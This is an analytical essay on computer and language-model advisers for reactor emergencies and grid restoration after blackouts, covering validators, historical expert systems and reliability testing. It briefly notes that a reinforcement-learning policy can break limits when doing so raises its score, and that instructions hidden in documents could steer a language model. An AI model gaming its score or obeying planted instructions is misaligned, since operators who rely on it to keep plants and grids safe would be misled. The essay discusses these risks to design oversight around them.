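A nuclear reactor can have a stricter deadline. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of 6.6 hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. At high power, neutrons destroy most of the xenon as it forms. After the reactor trips, that destruction stops, but the iodine keeps decaying. Xenon-135 decays more slowly, with a half-life of 9.1 hours, so it accumulates for several hours before it declines.

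If I₀ and X₀ are the amounts of iodine and xenon at the moment of the trip, the amount of xenon t hours later is

X(t) = X₀e^(−bt) + I₀ × a/(a − b) × (e^(−bt) − e^(−at))

where a is 0.1055 and b is 0.0758, the hourly decay rates of iodine and xenon. Suppose the reactor holds three times as much iodine as xenon when it trips. The xenon rises to 1.2 times its original level after one hour and peaks at nearly 1.8 times after about eight. It takes about 25 hours to fall back to where it started.

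Operators compensate for xenon by withdrawing control rods, which also absorb neutrons, but they can withdraw only so many. If this reactor can overcome 1.4 times the original xenon, it can't restart from just over two hours after the trip until nearly 18 hours after it. The capacity to overcome xenon shrinks as the fuel ages, so shortly after refuelling the same reactor might be able to restart at any time.

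A program can calculate this deadline better than any operator, but whether the reactor should restart depends on what caused the trip. In February 1983 the automatic trip at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand. The staff restarted the reactor without realising that the automatic trip had failed. Three days later the automatic trip failed again. The US regulator then required plants to hold a formal review after each trip before restarting.

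An expert system could do part of that review, such as checking whether every breaker opened in the right order. But the people responsible must also judge whether the explanation accounts for all the evidence, and a program with an incomplete list of causes is poorly suited to that. The xenon deadline puts pressure on them, since a third hour of investigation may lose most of a day's output. That loss is usually worth accepting, because restarting with a broken protection system could be far worse.

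### From one generator to a whole grid

Most large plants need power from the grid to start, so they can't start when the grid is down. Restoration therefore begins with a black start, which uses a plant that can start without grid power. This is typically a hydroelectric plant or gas turbine with its own batteries or diesel generator. Zou, Nikzad and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage*.

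1. Operators divide the dead grid into sections, each with a plant that can black-start.
2. In each section, they energise lines from that plant to others that need starting power. They also connect a few customers, which helps keep the voltage and the power balance steady.
3. Once most plants are running, they reconnect the remaining customers in blocks.
4. They join the sections, or islands, back into one grid.

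Each of these steps can undo the earlier ones. A lightly loaded line raises the voltage, as happened in Spain before its grid collapsed, so operators may have to connect a shunt reactor or some customers along with the line. A large plant draws power while it starts, which adds load to the small plant supplying it.

Joining two islands requires good timing. If one runs at 50.00 Hz and the other at 50.05 Hz, their voltages drift in and out of step once every 20 seconds. If the breaker may close only when they are within 10 degrees of each other, the window for closing it lasts about 1.1 seconds in each cycle. Automatic synchronisers handle this well, and a relay can stop a person from closing the breaker at the wrong moment.

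### How much load to pick up at once

When operators reconnect customers, the load on the generators jumps and the frequency falls. A governor on each generator then admits more fuel, steam or water. Droop is the fall in frequency that takes a generator from no output to full output. With 5% droop on an isolated 50 Hz grid, a 100 MW generator reaches full output when the frequency has fallen by 2.5 Hz. If it runs alone and picks up 10 MW, a tenth of its capacity, the frequency settles 0.25 Hz lower. If the frequency may fall by no more than 0.5 Hz, operators could reconnect at most 20 MW at once, provided the generator has that much to spare.

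But the frequency dips further before it settles, because the governor needs time to respond. Suppose the rotating parts store as much energy as the generator produces in four seconds at full output, and the turbine can add 5 MW every second. After a 10 MW pick-up the frequency starts to fall at

50 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 100) = 0.625 Hz a second

The turbine takes two seconds to make up the shortfall. Over that time, the rate at which the frequency falls shrinks steadily from 0.625 Hz per second to zero, so the dip is half of 0.625 × 2, or 0.625 Hz, which exceeds the 0.5 Hz limit. In this simple model the dip grows with the square of the block's size, so the largest safe block is about 8.9 MW instead of 20 MW.

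As a rule of thumb, operators often keep each block of load below 5% of the running capacity, or 5 MW here. The rule is stricter than necessary for this generator. But if the turbine could add only 1 MW every second, a 5 MW block would cause a frequency dip of 0.78 Hz, and the safe limit would be 4 MW. A program that encoded the rule would therefore allow blocks that are too large on every grid with slow turbines.

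The size of the block is also uncertain. After a long outage, refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different times all switch on together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy*, note that the load can start at several times its normal level and stay elevated for minutes to hours. A district that usually draws 4 MW might draw 10 MW, and cause the 0.625 Hz dip when the operators expected 0.1 Hz.

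Small risks also add up. If an island needs 40 pick-ups and each has a 1% chance of making it collapse, the chance of at least one collapse is about 33%. If the risk per pick-up is 0.1%, that chance falls to about 4%. Each collapse may force the operators to repeat the black start, so checking every step is worth considerable delay.

### The restoration expert systems

*Development of a Knowledge Based System for Power System Restoration* (Sakaguchi and Matsumoto, 1983) describes a program built at Mitsubishi Electric from operators' rules of thumb. The rules proposed how to restore supply, and a separate numerical calculation checked that no line would be overloaded. Sakaguchi and Matsumoto intended the program for automatic control and expected it to serve large power systems.

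In 1991, Daniel Kirschen and Terry Volkmann published a design for a restoration program that separated strategic from tactical reasoning. The strategic part sets a goal, such as getting power to a particular steam plant before its boiler cools, and the tactical part works out which breakers to close. If a breaker jams, the program can keep the goal and find a new route, but if the steam plant is damaged, it needs a new goal. This separation makes the rules easier to write and correct, although it is unclear whether any utility relied on the program in a real blackout.

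Japanese companies went furthest in bringing restoration programs into control rooms. Automatic equipment at their substations already carried out some of the written restoration rules, but after a total blackout people still had to decide where the initial power would come from. Tokyo Electric Power and Mitsubishi Electric built a prototype, described in *Development of a guidance method for power system restoration*, that gave operators a plan, revised it after new faults, and accepted their changes. Another Japanese program turned each station's written procedures into rules and produced all the restoration steps for a model grid in about half a second. A 1990 paper reported the implementation of a real-time restoration guide in a dispatching centre. This was an advance on a prototype, but an installed guide can go decades without being used in a blackout.

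The most detailed design is DAFFOR, an advisory program that Kostić developed with Électricité de France (EDF), the French power company, and described in *Decision Aid Function for Restoration of Transmission Power Systems After a Blackout* (1997). It could suggest the next action or assess one that an operator proposed. For each goal, it listed the valid actions, ranked them by rules and tested them in a built-in simulator, which allowed for the time needed to telephone someone in the field.

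A second part of DAFFOR compared incoming measurements with the simulator's predictions. A mismatch meant that something unforeseen had happened, so the program could reason again from the grid's actual state. The pump program would have started the standby pump without checking whether the pressure rose as expected, a check that might have exposed the clogged strainer.

Kostić tested the prototype on part of the French national grid, a simplified regional grid and a standard American test network, and reported very good efficiency. In some of the tests, a colleague played the operator. When she finished the thesis, the program was about to be connected to EDF's training simulator but had not yet run there or in a control room.

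She also found it hard to write rules for reconnecting customers, a stage that earlier research had largely neglected. She used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best sequences found so far, to find good reconnection sequences for particular starting conditions. Turning these into general rules would have needed further work, so she sorted them into a decision tree that picks a stored sequence to suit the situation.

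### Restoring Spain and Portugal

After a high-voltage cascade blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restored power partly by black-starting their own plants and partly by drawing electricity from France and Morocco.

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The grids collapse |
| 12:43 | A substation at Hernani, near the French border, is live again |
| 13:30 | A 400 kV link between France and Catalonia is back in service |
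| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 18:36 | A link to Spain reconnects Portugal to the European grid |
| About 23:00 | Spain has about 51% of its demand back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | All of Spain's transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of its demand back |

The Hernani and 07:00 entries come from Red Eléctrica (2025), and the number of islands comes from Power Peak Digest. Power Magazine describes three main restoration areas in Spain, so some areas presumably contained several islands. The times for the French link and for half of Spain's demand come from *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis of public data.

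Imports helped, but Linnert and colleagues estimate that they reached only up to 2 GW from France and 0.9 GW from Morocco, when Spain had been using about 25 GW. Gas plants supplied much of the power, raising their output from about 5 GW before the collapse to 12 GW. The four Spanish reactors that had been running shut down safely, with emergency generators powering their cooling, and took no part in the restoration. In Portugal, Tapada do Outeiro, a 990 MW gas plant, started without power from the grid and supplied the north, while a hydroelectric plant and a link to Spain supplied the south.

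Attempts to build up islands by black start failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to supply those regions from their neighbours. Some lines tripped repeatedly. Voice communications also failed at power stations and local network companies, but the national grid operators' systems kept working.

For comparison, Kostić records that a French blackout in 1978 cut off 29,000 MW, more than three-quarters of the country's load. Operators restored 55% of the load in three hours and all of it in ten. Spain needed more than ten hours to restore half of its load. The comparison is a little unfair to Spain, since part of the French grid stayed live and could help restart the rest.

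### What a program could have solved

A planning program can't repair a generator that won't start, but it could have replanned quickly after each failed attempt, for example by working out which neighbouring region had enough spare power and which lines to energise first. The Japanese prototype and DAFFOR were both designed for this kind of surprise. The number of hours it would have saved is unknown, because faster planning would have helped only if the operators were waiting for a plan rather than for a generator to start.

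Lost communications would have hampered a program as well. A program advising a national control room needs measurements from the plants and someone to pass on its instructions. Giving plants limited authority to act on their own might help more than improving the central program. Rules agreed in advance could let a plant that has lost contact start itself, energise one particular line and hold the frequency at 50 Hz. The plant should not connect to another island without checking that the two are in step.

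Solar power that operators could not control also made the islands unstable. Suppose a district needs 10 MW and its rooftop panels can supply 6 MW. When operators reconnect the district, the panels stay off for a few minutes, so the generator has to supply the full 10 MW. When the panels switch back on, the load drops to 4 MW. Generators can handle this drop in one district, but if the panels in ten such districts switch on together, the generators are suddenly producing 60 MW too much. A program could space out the reconnections if it had good estimates of the solar output. In Spain, operators had few measurements of small solar plants, so a program would have had only rough estimates to use.

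The European expert panel recommends mostly practical remedies. According to Power Magazine, these include realistic black-start tests every three years, joint training for the companies involved, and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network. The panel also wants clear rules for reconnecting small solar plants. These rules would be easy to put into a program once someone has worked them out.

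### Optimisation

Recent planning programs calculate the restart sequence instead of taking it from specialists' rules. Zou and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming to look for the fastest plan that satisfies every constraint. A plan includes yes-or-no choices, such as whether to close a breaker at a given step, and quantities, such as a plant's output. One constraint limits the first dip in frequency, and they recalculate this constraint as more generators come online. Each time they calculate a plan, they keep only its first step, then plan again from the new state.

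The simulation used a small grid with nine connection points and three generators, with one action every two minutes. Without a frequency limit, the plan was fast but caused dips of more than 3 Hz, which in practice would trigger automatic disconnections. With the 5% rule, the dips still reached 2 Hz. The paper's method kept them within the chosen limit of 1 Hz and restored the grid in 94 minutes. Adding a 10 MW battery to soften the effect of reconnecting load cut this to 50 minutes, but a few dips slightly exceeded the limit.

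A more detailed simulator gave consistent results. But the planner covers a single island and ignores voltage, so it can't predict whether an unloaded line will push the voltage too high. *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics* (2025) also uses a nine-point grid, and checks its planner against a search of all the workable switching sequences for the first ten steps. This is a demanding test, but the number of sequences grows too fast for anyone to run it on a national grid.

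### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a numerical score. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses a score that rises with restored load and falls with power losses and broken limits. Once trained, such a program can choose actions very quickly. But a penalty only discourages unsafe actions. Breaking a limit can still raise the score if it restores enough extra load, so a separate check is necessary before anyone closes a real breaker.

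### A language model with a power-flow check

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4, a language model, plans how to restore power on the local networks that deliver it to customers. The checking is separate from the planning.

1. An ordinary program lists the actions that are possible now: connect a load, repair a line, close a switch or start a local generator. It then ranks them and keeps a shortlist.
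2. The language model combines the shortlisted actions into four to six plans of several steps.
3. A power-flow calculation simulates each plan and marks it infeasible if any voltage strays more than 5% from normal or any line is overloaded.
4. The language model chooses among the evaluated plans, and the simulated network carries out only the first action. Then the cycle repeats.

The power-flow calculation is a validator, a separate check that an action must pass before anyone carries it out. Sakaguchi and Matsumoto's overload check served much the same purpose 43 years earlier. If the language model's output is unusable, the system uses a fixed formula to choose the plan instead.

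Chowdhury and Li compared the planner with other methods on 25 simulated outages for each network. The table gives the restored load, weighted by importance, after 10 or 15 actions on the two larger networks.

| Method | 69 points, 10 actions | 69 points, 15 actions | 118 points, 10 actions | 118 points, 15 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model in separate roles | 3.20 | 4.28 | 3.23 | 4.63 |
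| Tree search (simulates many possible sequences) | 3.01 | 4.01 | 2.47 | 4.47 |
| Language model doing everything in one call | 2.38 | 3.51 | 2.26 | 3.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, actor-critic | 2.39 | 2.75 | 2.18 | 3.48 |
| Reinforcement learning, deep Q-network | 2.24 | 2.07 | 1.98 | 3.21 |

The planner came first in every column, and also on a smaller network. Its lead over tree search was only 3% to 7% in five of the six settings, and Chowdhury and Li don't report how much the results varied between outages. The language model in a single call had the same shortlist and power-flow check but did worse than tree search every time, so the check alone doesn't produce good plans. Chowdhury and Li also didn't test the fixed formula as the regular way to choose a plan, so it's unclear how much the language model's own choices contributed.

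The reinforcement-learning programs may have been weak baselines. One of them restored less on the 69-point network with 15 actions than with 10, which suggests it was poorly trained.

The planner took about one to three minutes per action and averaged 26 minutes for a whole outage. That is far too slow for Spain's 90-second collapse but may be acceptable for restoration, where operators already wait between steps. The planner also outputs a reason for each choice, such as that the chosen plan restores a critical load and the alternatives don't. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an optimiser decides which grid sensors to restore, and the language model only generates explanations of the plan and answers to operators' questions. This gives up any benefit from the model's planning, but the model's mistakes can't change the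 plan.

### From simulation to a real grid

All of these recent results come from simulations that leave out much of what went wrong in Spain. In Chowdhury and Li's test, repairing a line counts as one action, just like closing a switch, although a repair may take a crew all day. Their validator also uses the same model of the network as the test, so its predictions are bound to be right. On a real network, a breaker that the model lists as open may be closed, and the validator could then approve a dangerous action.

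Their check also calculates only the steady state after each action. That is reasonable for a local network with a strong supply, but during a black start the collapse may come from the first dip in frequency, which a steady-state calculation doesn't include. *Data Center-Aware Load Pickup in Power System Restoration* (2026) checks frequency as well as power flow, and retries some failed steps with a smaller load. Retrying with less is a sensible rule for any such planner, since picking up a smaller block delays restoration by only a few minutes, compared with possibly hours if the island collapses.

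Many utilities already restore power automatically on a smaller scale, using systems that locate a fault on a local line, isolate it and reconnect the customers around it within minutes. The rest of the grid is still live, so it supplies power and holds the frequency steady. After a full blackout there is no live grid to do this, and operators still rely on restoration plans prepared in advance.

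The case for letting a planner act alone is also weaker here than it was for Spain's shunt reactors. Operators who take a step every few minutes usually have time to review a recommendation, and they may know from a telephone call that a plant is damaged. Automatic equipment already handles the fast parts of the job, such as the governor's response and the closing of a breaker between two islands. An advisory program that calculates how much load operators can safely reconnect next would remove much of the guesswork while leaving them in control of the breakers. Grid operators could test one in the joint restoration exercises that the European panel wants, where a wrong recommendation would do no harm.

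## Why did expert systems in nuclear control rooms remain advisers, and do language models change that?

Nuclear engineers began building computer programs for handling emergencies soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. Almost all the programs they built for control rooms only gave advice, less because of the quality of that advice than because it was hard to prove it would always be good. Language models mostly make this harder to prove.

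### REACTOR

*REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) describes an expert system that EG&G Idaho, an American engineering contractor, was developing to help operators diagnose and treat reactor accidents. The system was meant to identify which accident had happened (an event-oriented strategy) and to find any vital function that was failing, such as cooling the core, and equipment that could restore it (a function-oriented strategy). Nelson recorded the equipment in response trees, which are diagrams of the different ways to provide a function.

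The rules below are invented, but they show how such a program could handle a broken pipe in the circuit that carries heat away from the core. The reactor shuts down automatically after such a break, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps have to replace the lost water.

1. If pressure in the cooling circuit is falling and radiation in the containment building is rising, then coolant is leaking into the building.
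2. If coolant is leaking and little emergency water is flowing, then core cooling is failing.
3. If core cooling is failing, then recommend the first path on the response tree that works: high-pressure pump A, high-pressure pump B, or lowering the pressure until the low-pressure pumps can force water in.

Suppose the readings match rule 1 and pump A has no power. Rule 1 leads to rule 2, and rule 3 skips pump A and recommends pump B. If pump B then fails, the program moves to the next path without a new diagnosis.

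An expert system might not have prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The operators there cut the flow of cooling water because their training had stressed the danger of a full pressuriser. A specialist with the same training could have written a rule based on that lesson in 1978, and the program would then have recommended the same mistake.

The approach got as far as a prototype called the Response Tree expert system. The NRC sponsored two human-factors experiments on it, according to *Experimental applications of an expert system to operator problem solving*.

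### Following procedures and replacing operators

Other builders started from the written emergency procedures, which spared them much of the knowledge acquisition. Uhrig (1989), in *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, describes a program being tested at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan that encoded the procedures in about 250 rules. It read the plant's data directly, checked all the rules in under a second and recommended the next steps within seconds of a change. Operators could ask for the reasons behind its recommendations.

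Researchers in Japan wanted to replace the operator. *Development of Operator Thinking Model and Its Application to Nuclear Reactor Plant* (Miki, Endou and Himeno, 1991) describes their experiments on the training simulator of Joyo, an experimental fast reactor. In one, sodium coolant leaked while the leak detectors were broken. The researchers recorded what the operator said and did. Operators usually formed a hypothesis about the fault and checked it against new readings. When the plant deteriorated too fast for that, they dealt directly with whatever was furthest from normal.

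The emergency program copied this faster behaviour. It scored each of the plant's goals, such as removing heat, by

attainment = 1 − |f(x)|

where x is the relative deviation from the normal value. The function f is zero for small deviations and reaches 1 or −1 at the limit where the reactor trips. For example, suppose that f ignores deviations up to 5%, that the trip comes at 20%, and that f follows a straight line in between. If heat removal is 11% below normal, f is −(11 − 5)/(20 − 5) = −0.4 and the attainment is 0.6.

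The program then chose an action by adding its expected effect to the current trend. For example, if power is heading for 108%, the trip limit is 106%, and each step of the control rods lowers power by 1.5 points, one step isn't enough, so the program chooses two. If it found no suitable action in time, it decided when to trip the reactor.

Miki and colleagues called the method "very effective" for building a replacement for the operator. Their evidence was that a small trial version on a workstation could make decisions in real time. This shows that the program was fast enough, but not that its decisions were good. Its figures for the effect of each action were also for a normal plant at full power, although it was meant to handle abnormal conditions.

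### What the plants used

Uhrig cites a survey by Bernard and Washio that found 287 expert systems for the commercial electric power industry, including 145 in the United States and 71 in Japan. The largest groups were for decision support (20.5%) and real-time diagnosis (15%), while 8.7%, or about 25 systems, were for control.

Most of these were meant to help operators, but most of the programs in use, particularly in the United States, worked outside the control room or served other staff. They planned refuelling, tracked maintenance and advised welders. One was CLEO, short for "Clone of Leo", named after the specialist whose knowledge it held. Planning the moves to refuel a test reactor had taken days or weeks, and CLEO could list them in under 30 seconds. Engineers can check such a list before anyone moves fuel.

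At the Savannah River government production reactors in South Carolina, a program had monitored 235 alarms for several years, displaying a diagnosis and naming the procedure to follow. At Indian Point 2, a commercial power plant near New York, a program that classified emergencies ran alongside normal operations and in training. Every system Uhrig describes gave advice, and only the Kuosheng program dealt with safety-related systems.

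### Why they stayed advisers

The hardest problem was testing. If each of 235 alarms can be on or off, there are 2²³⁵ combinations, which is more than 5 × 10⁷⁰. Most can never occur, but nobody has a complete list of those that can. Uhrig warned that expert systems might have too many states for exhaustive testing. Seven years later, specialists at a meeting in Manchester still knew of no fully developed, reliable method for checking them, according to the IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998). Engineers can test a sample of cases, but then need a statistical argument about the rest.

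The Manchester specialists also found that commercial tools could not guarantee a response time. The programs could slow down as their knowledge bases grew, which is a serious fault in a system that has to act before a deadline.

Poor plant data was another obstacle. Older plants lose design information, especially about small changes that nobody properly recorded. The strainer shared by both pumps in the earlier example is the kind of detail that gets lost. Sensors can also give a program wrong readings, which is why researchers at Ohio State University were working on diagnosis from conflicting data.

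According to the IAEA, a regulator deciding whether to license such a program was likely to ask whether it was the operators' only source of advice, what would happen if they acted on bad advice, and how the builders justified any figure for its reliability. These questions are easier to answer for an adviser that can read the plant's data but can't operate equipment. The Manchester report did not recommend letting such systems control safety-related equipment directly. The IAEA also recorded that specialists who met in Vienna in 1988 complained of an often casual approach to development, which did not help the builders' case.

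Legal liability may also have helped keep expert systems in an advisory role, although Uhrig does not list it among the obstacles. An operator who approves each step clearly remains responsible for it, but it is less clear who is responsible when a program decides alone.

He did worry that operators might ignore the program when they needed it, or depend on it and overlook readings that contradicted it. Uhrig describes how the NRC handled the risk of over-dependence with a program for its own emergency centre, where the person running the program was only one participant in the discussion. That precaution is sensible for a regulator's team, but a control-room crew with ten minutes to act has little time for discussion.

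The specialists disagreed about the most severe accidents. Uhrig thought expert systems could be the best preparation for them, because operators get little training in such events and very few people in the country could judge the state of a damaged reactor's containment. The Manchester report described human flexibility as essential in extreme accidents, because it is hard to specify in advance what a computer should do. Both positions are reasonable, and together they support using an expert system as an adviser, since it can supply knowledge that nobody on site has, but its rules for such accidents are its least tested.

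### Emergency procedures at Beznau

According to the trade magazine NS Energy, the Beznau nuclear plant in Switzerland was the first to fully use Westinghouse's Compro program for its emergency procedures. Crews had trained with Compro on a simulator since 1997, and the Swiss regulator approved it for the control room in 2000.

1. The shift supervisor follows the first emergency procedure on Compro, which reads the plant's data, recommends a course of action and waits for the supervisor before moving on.
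2. Other operators watch the plant on conventional instruments.
3. At certain key steps, fewer than ten in each procedure, the supervisor checks Compro's reading against those instruments.
4. An engineer on call arrives, usually within 15 minutes, and uses mainly conventional instruments to decide which procedure fits the event. The engineer then compares that choice with the supervisor's.
5. If the conventional instruments contradict Compro, the crew switches it off and continues on paper.

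Compro probably won approval because it required so little trust. It follows existing written procedures, and the plant can do without it at any moment. The engineer also forms an opinion before comparing it with the program's, which should protect against automation bias better than asking someone to approve a recommendation already on the screen. However, this arrangement requires another expert, who may arrive after the first decisions.

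These checks can catch a failed computer or bad data, but they can't catch a mistake in the procedure, because the paper version contains the same mistake. They also depend on the conventional instruments having their own sensors. If one stuck sensor feeds both displays, the supervisor will see the same wrong reading on both. NS Energy reports that the crews' awareness of the plant improved but gives no measurements.

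### What a language model adds and loses

Compro needs procedures that someone has prepared for it. A language model can read a procedure or a maintenance note as written. It can connect "the valve won't seat" with a rule about valves that fail to close, even if nobody listed that wording. It can also suggest an action for a fault that no rule covers.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an adviser on a laboratory rig that imitates a small reactor. The model received 31 live measurements. The rig was producing no power although its electrical readings were not zero, and the model correctly attributed this to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment. It then recommended moving the rods in steps of 5%, with 30 seconds between steps. This was good advice, but one written rule about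 rod position could have given the same diagnosis, so the case is little evidence of how well the model would handle faults that nobody foresaw.

Researchers are also testing models on the examination that American reactor operators must pass. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) compares ways of preparing models for it. A good score would show that a model can answer questions about the material, but human candidates must also pass an operating test on a simulator, which is much closer to the job.

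An expert system gives the same answer to the same readings every time, while a language model may not, and a company that hosts one may change it without notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may also invent the names of components or ignore the limits of the equipment. It recommends using a fixed version of the model, logging that version with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update.

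A language model's reasons are also harder to trace than an expert system's. The Manchester report called for every item in a knowledge base to be traceable to a design document or a specialist. A language model can write a convincing reason for its recommendation, but that reason is also model output and may not describe what produced the recommendation. Exhaustive testing was already impractical for large expert systems. If a model accepts free text, even listing its possible inputs is impractical, and somebody could hide instructions to the model in a document it reads.

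Plants could avoid most of these problems by using the model only to draft rules. Engineers would check each draft against the procedure it came from and test the finished rules, and the program in the control room would contain no language model. That program still could not handle faults that nobody had foreseen. Plants would also still need experts, because current methods of extracting plant knowledge from documents require human review wherever safety depends on the result, according to Vyas and colleagues. Reviewing a draft is probably quicker than interviewing a specialist, but easier to do carelessly.

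### The model proposes and a validator decides

Vyas and colleagues give the language model a larger role but no authority to act. When other software detects a fault, the model receives the plant's state and the relevant design information, and proposes an action. A validator accepts or rejects the proposal, and after a rejection the model gets the reason and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, an engineered fallback takes over. Conventional controllers run the plant throughout.

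One of the plants that Vyas and colleagues simulated has a main pump, a bypass pump, and three tanks that empty one after another into a fourth. Suppose the main pump fails while the first tank is emptying. The proposals in this table are invented, but the checks are ones they describe.

| Attempt | Proposal | Validator's finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open valve V219 and drain the tank through it | The plant has no valve V219 | Rejected |
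| 2 | Use the bypass route with the main pump on | The pump setting doesn't match the route | Rejected |
| 3 | Use the bypass route with the bypass pump on and the main pump off | The plant can reach this state, and every setting matches it | Carried out |

These checks only compare the proposal with a description of the plant, so they take almost no computation. Detecting other faults requires a simulation. In the second simulated plant, a chemical reaction gives off heat, and dirt builds up on the cooling surfaces. Eventually the cooling valve is fully open and the reactor is still too hot. A proposal to set a lower temperature would pass a check of names and ranges, but a simulation would show that the cooling can't achieve it. Reducing the flow of chemicals into the reactor would work, because the reaction would then give off less heat.

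### What gets past the validator

As in grid restoration, a validator can approve a harmful action if its model is wrong. Suppose the reaction gives off 10 kW for every litre a minute of inflow, and the dirty cooling system can remove 80 kW. The safe inflow is at most 8 litres a minute. If the simulation still uses an old figure of 90 kW for the cooling, it will accept 9 litres a minute. With 1,000 kg of a water-like liquid in the reactor, the extra 10 kW raises the temperature by about 0.14 °C a minute, or 5 °C in 35 minutes. Vyas and colleagues would add a monitor that compares the real plant with the prediction, much like the one in Kostić's restoration planner. The monitor should catch an error that takes effect this slowly, but it might miss one that causes damage within a minute.

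The validator may also accept an action that is possible but unnecessary. If a sensor fails in the plant with the tanks, the main pump still works, so switching to the bypass is an overreaction. Checking that the bypass route is available will not reveal this.

Time is a separate limit. Suppose the reactor will reach a dangerous temperature in 120 seconds and the fallback needs 40 seconds to work, so the fallback must start by second 80. If the model takes 20 seconds to propose an action and the simulation takes 15 to check it, there is time for only two attempts. The validator may correctly reject a late proposal, or it may accept one based on readings that no longer match the plant. Checking the current readings just before acting would help. Vyas and colleagues consider remotely hosted models suitable where a decision can take tens of seconds, but rule out language models where the plant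 needs a reaction within milliseconds.

They also conclude that the validator, the plant knowledge and the existing safety systems affect the result more than the choice of model. This may be true of models of similar quality, but a validator doesn't make a poor model safe. Suppose a validator accepts every good proposal and 5% of the bad ones. If 60% of a model's proposals are good, then out of 100 proposals the validator accepts 60 good ones and 2 bad ones, so about 3% of the accepted actions are bad. If only 10% are good, it accepts 10 good ones and 4.5 bad ones, and the share rises to 31%. Repeated attempts give bad proposals more chances to get through.

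The plant with the tanks may not need a language model. If it has two pumps and eight valves, each either on or off, there are only 1,024 combinations, and a program could test them all with the validator, which needs little compute. Vyas and colleagues agree that their method is the wrong tool where a rule base already covers the problem. A language model is worth adding when a good action is hard to find but easy to check. However, a validator for a whole nuclear plant would not be easy to build.

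### What the tests have shown

There is little evidence so far. Vyas and colleagues give no performance figures in their tutorial. The earlier paper *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agents controlled a mixing module and dealt with a clogged pipe after "only a few reprompts", but one fault isn't enough to establish a success rate.

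Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) report much better results on a narrower task in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*. They trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to choose control-rod movements that bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. The model came within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000. They ran 2,000 trials for each training set size, so the best version still missed the 1% range about 160 times, though never by more than 10%.

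This model wrote control actions directly, which brings it closer than any adviser to replacing an operator. But it made only one change of power, in a simulation of a healthy plant. Abnormal operation and sensor faults matter most in emergencies, and Lee and colleagues state that they have not addressed either. They present the model as one possible component among other safeguards.

In China, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, built a procedure adviser and tested it on a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a gas-cooled reactor. The program identifies what started the trouble, links each step of the procedure to the right place on the operator's screens, and estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake. If that risk is low, the program may help the operator find the right screen, but if it is high, the program may only suggest actions, which the operator must approve.

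When the operator is overloaded, this rule restricts the program most and adds approvals to the operator's work. That may be the right choice if the program is unreliable, but it gives the operator the least help when they need it most. The risk estimate can also take up to 150 seconds, and by then the operator may be several steps further on.

Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students for the trial, though they later refer to six participants. They report that the program's predicted times for the steps closely matched the recorded times. They don't report how often the program's support led to a better decision, so the trial tested its model of the operator more than its value as an adviser.

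Regulators have not ruled out AI in nuclear plants. In joint principles published in 2024, the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators told developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed. The same year, the Californian utility PG&E began installing a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon plant to help staff search the plant's documents. That work takes place outside the control room, as did most of the work that expert systems did in 1989.

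## How can such a program be shown to be reliable enough?

The builders of nuclear expert systems could not prove that their programs would always give good advice. Engineers accept that other safety equipment can fail, and they limit how often it may do so. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only occasionally, each level specifies a range for the probability of failure on demand.

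| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Tests needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 |

The last column comes from an annex to the standard and uses the stricter end of each band. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the annex.

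Engineers choose a level by working back from how often an accident would be acceptable. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once in ten years, and managers will accept an explosion once in 50,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, a probability of 0.0002, which falls in SIL 3. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes SIL 3 as reducing risk by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

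### How many tests a claim needs

If a program fails on a fraction p of all demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below p, engineers need this chance to be no more than 5%. That requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

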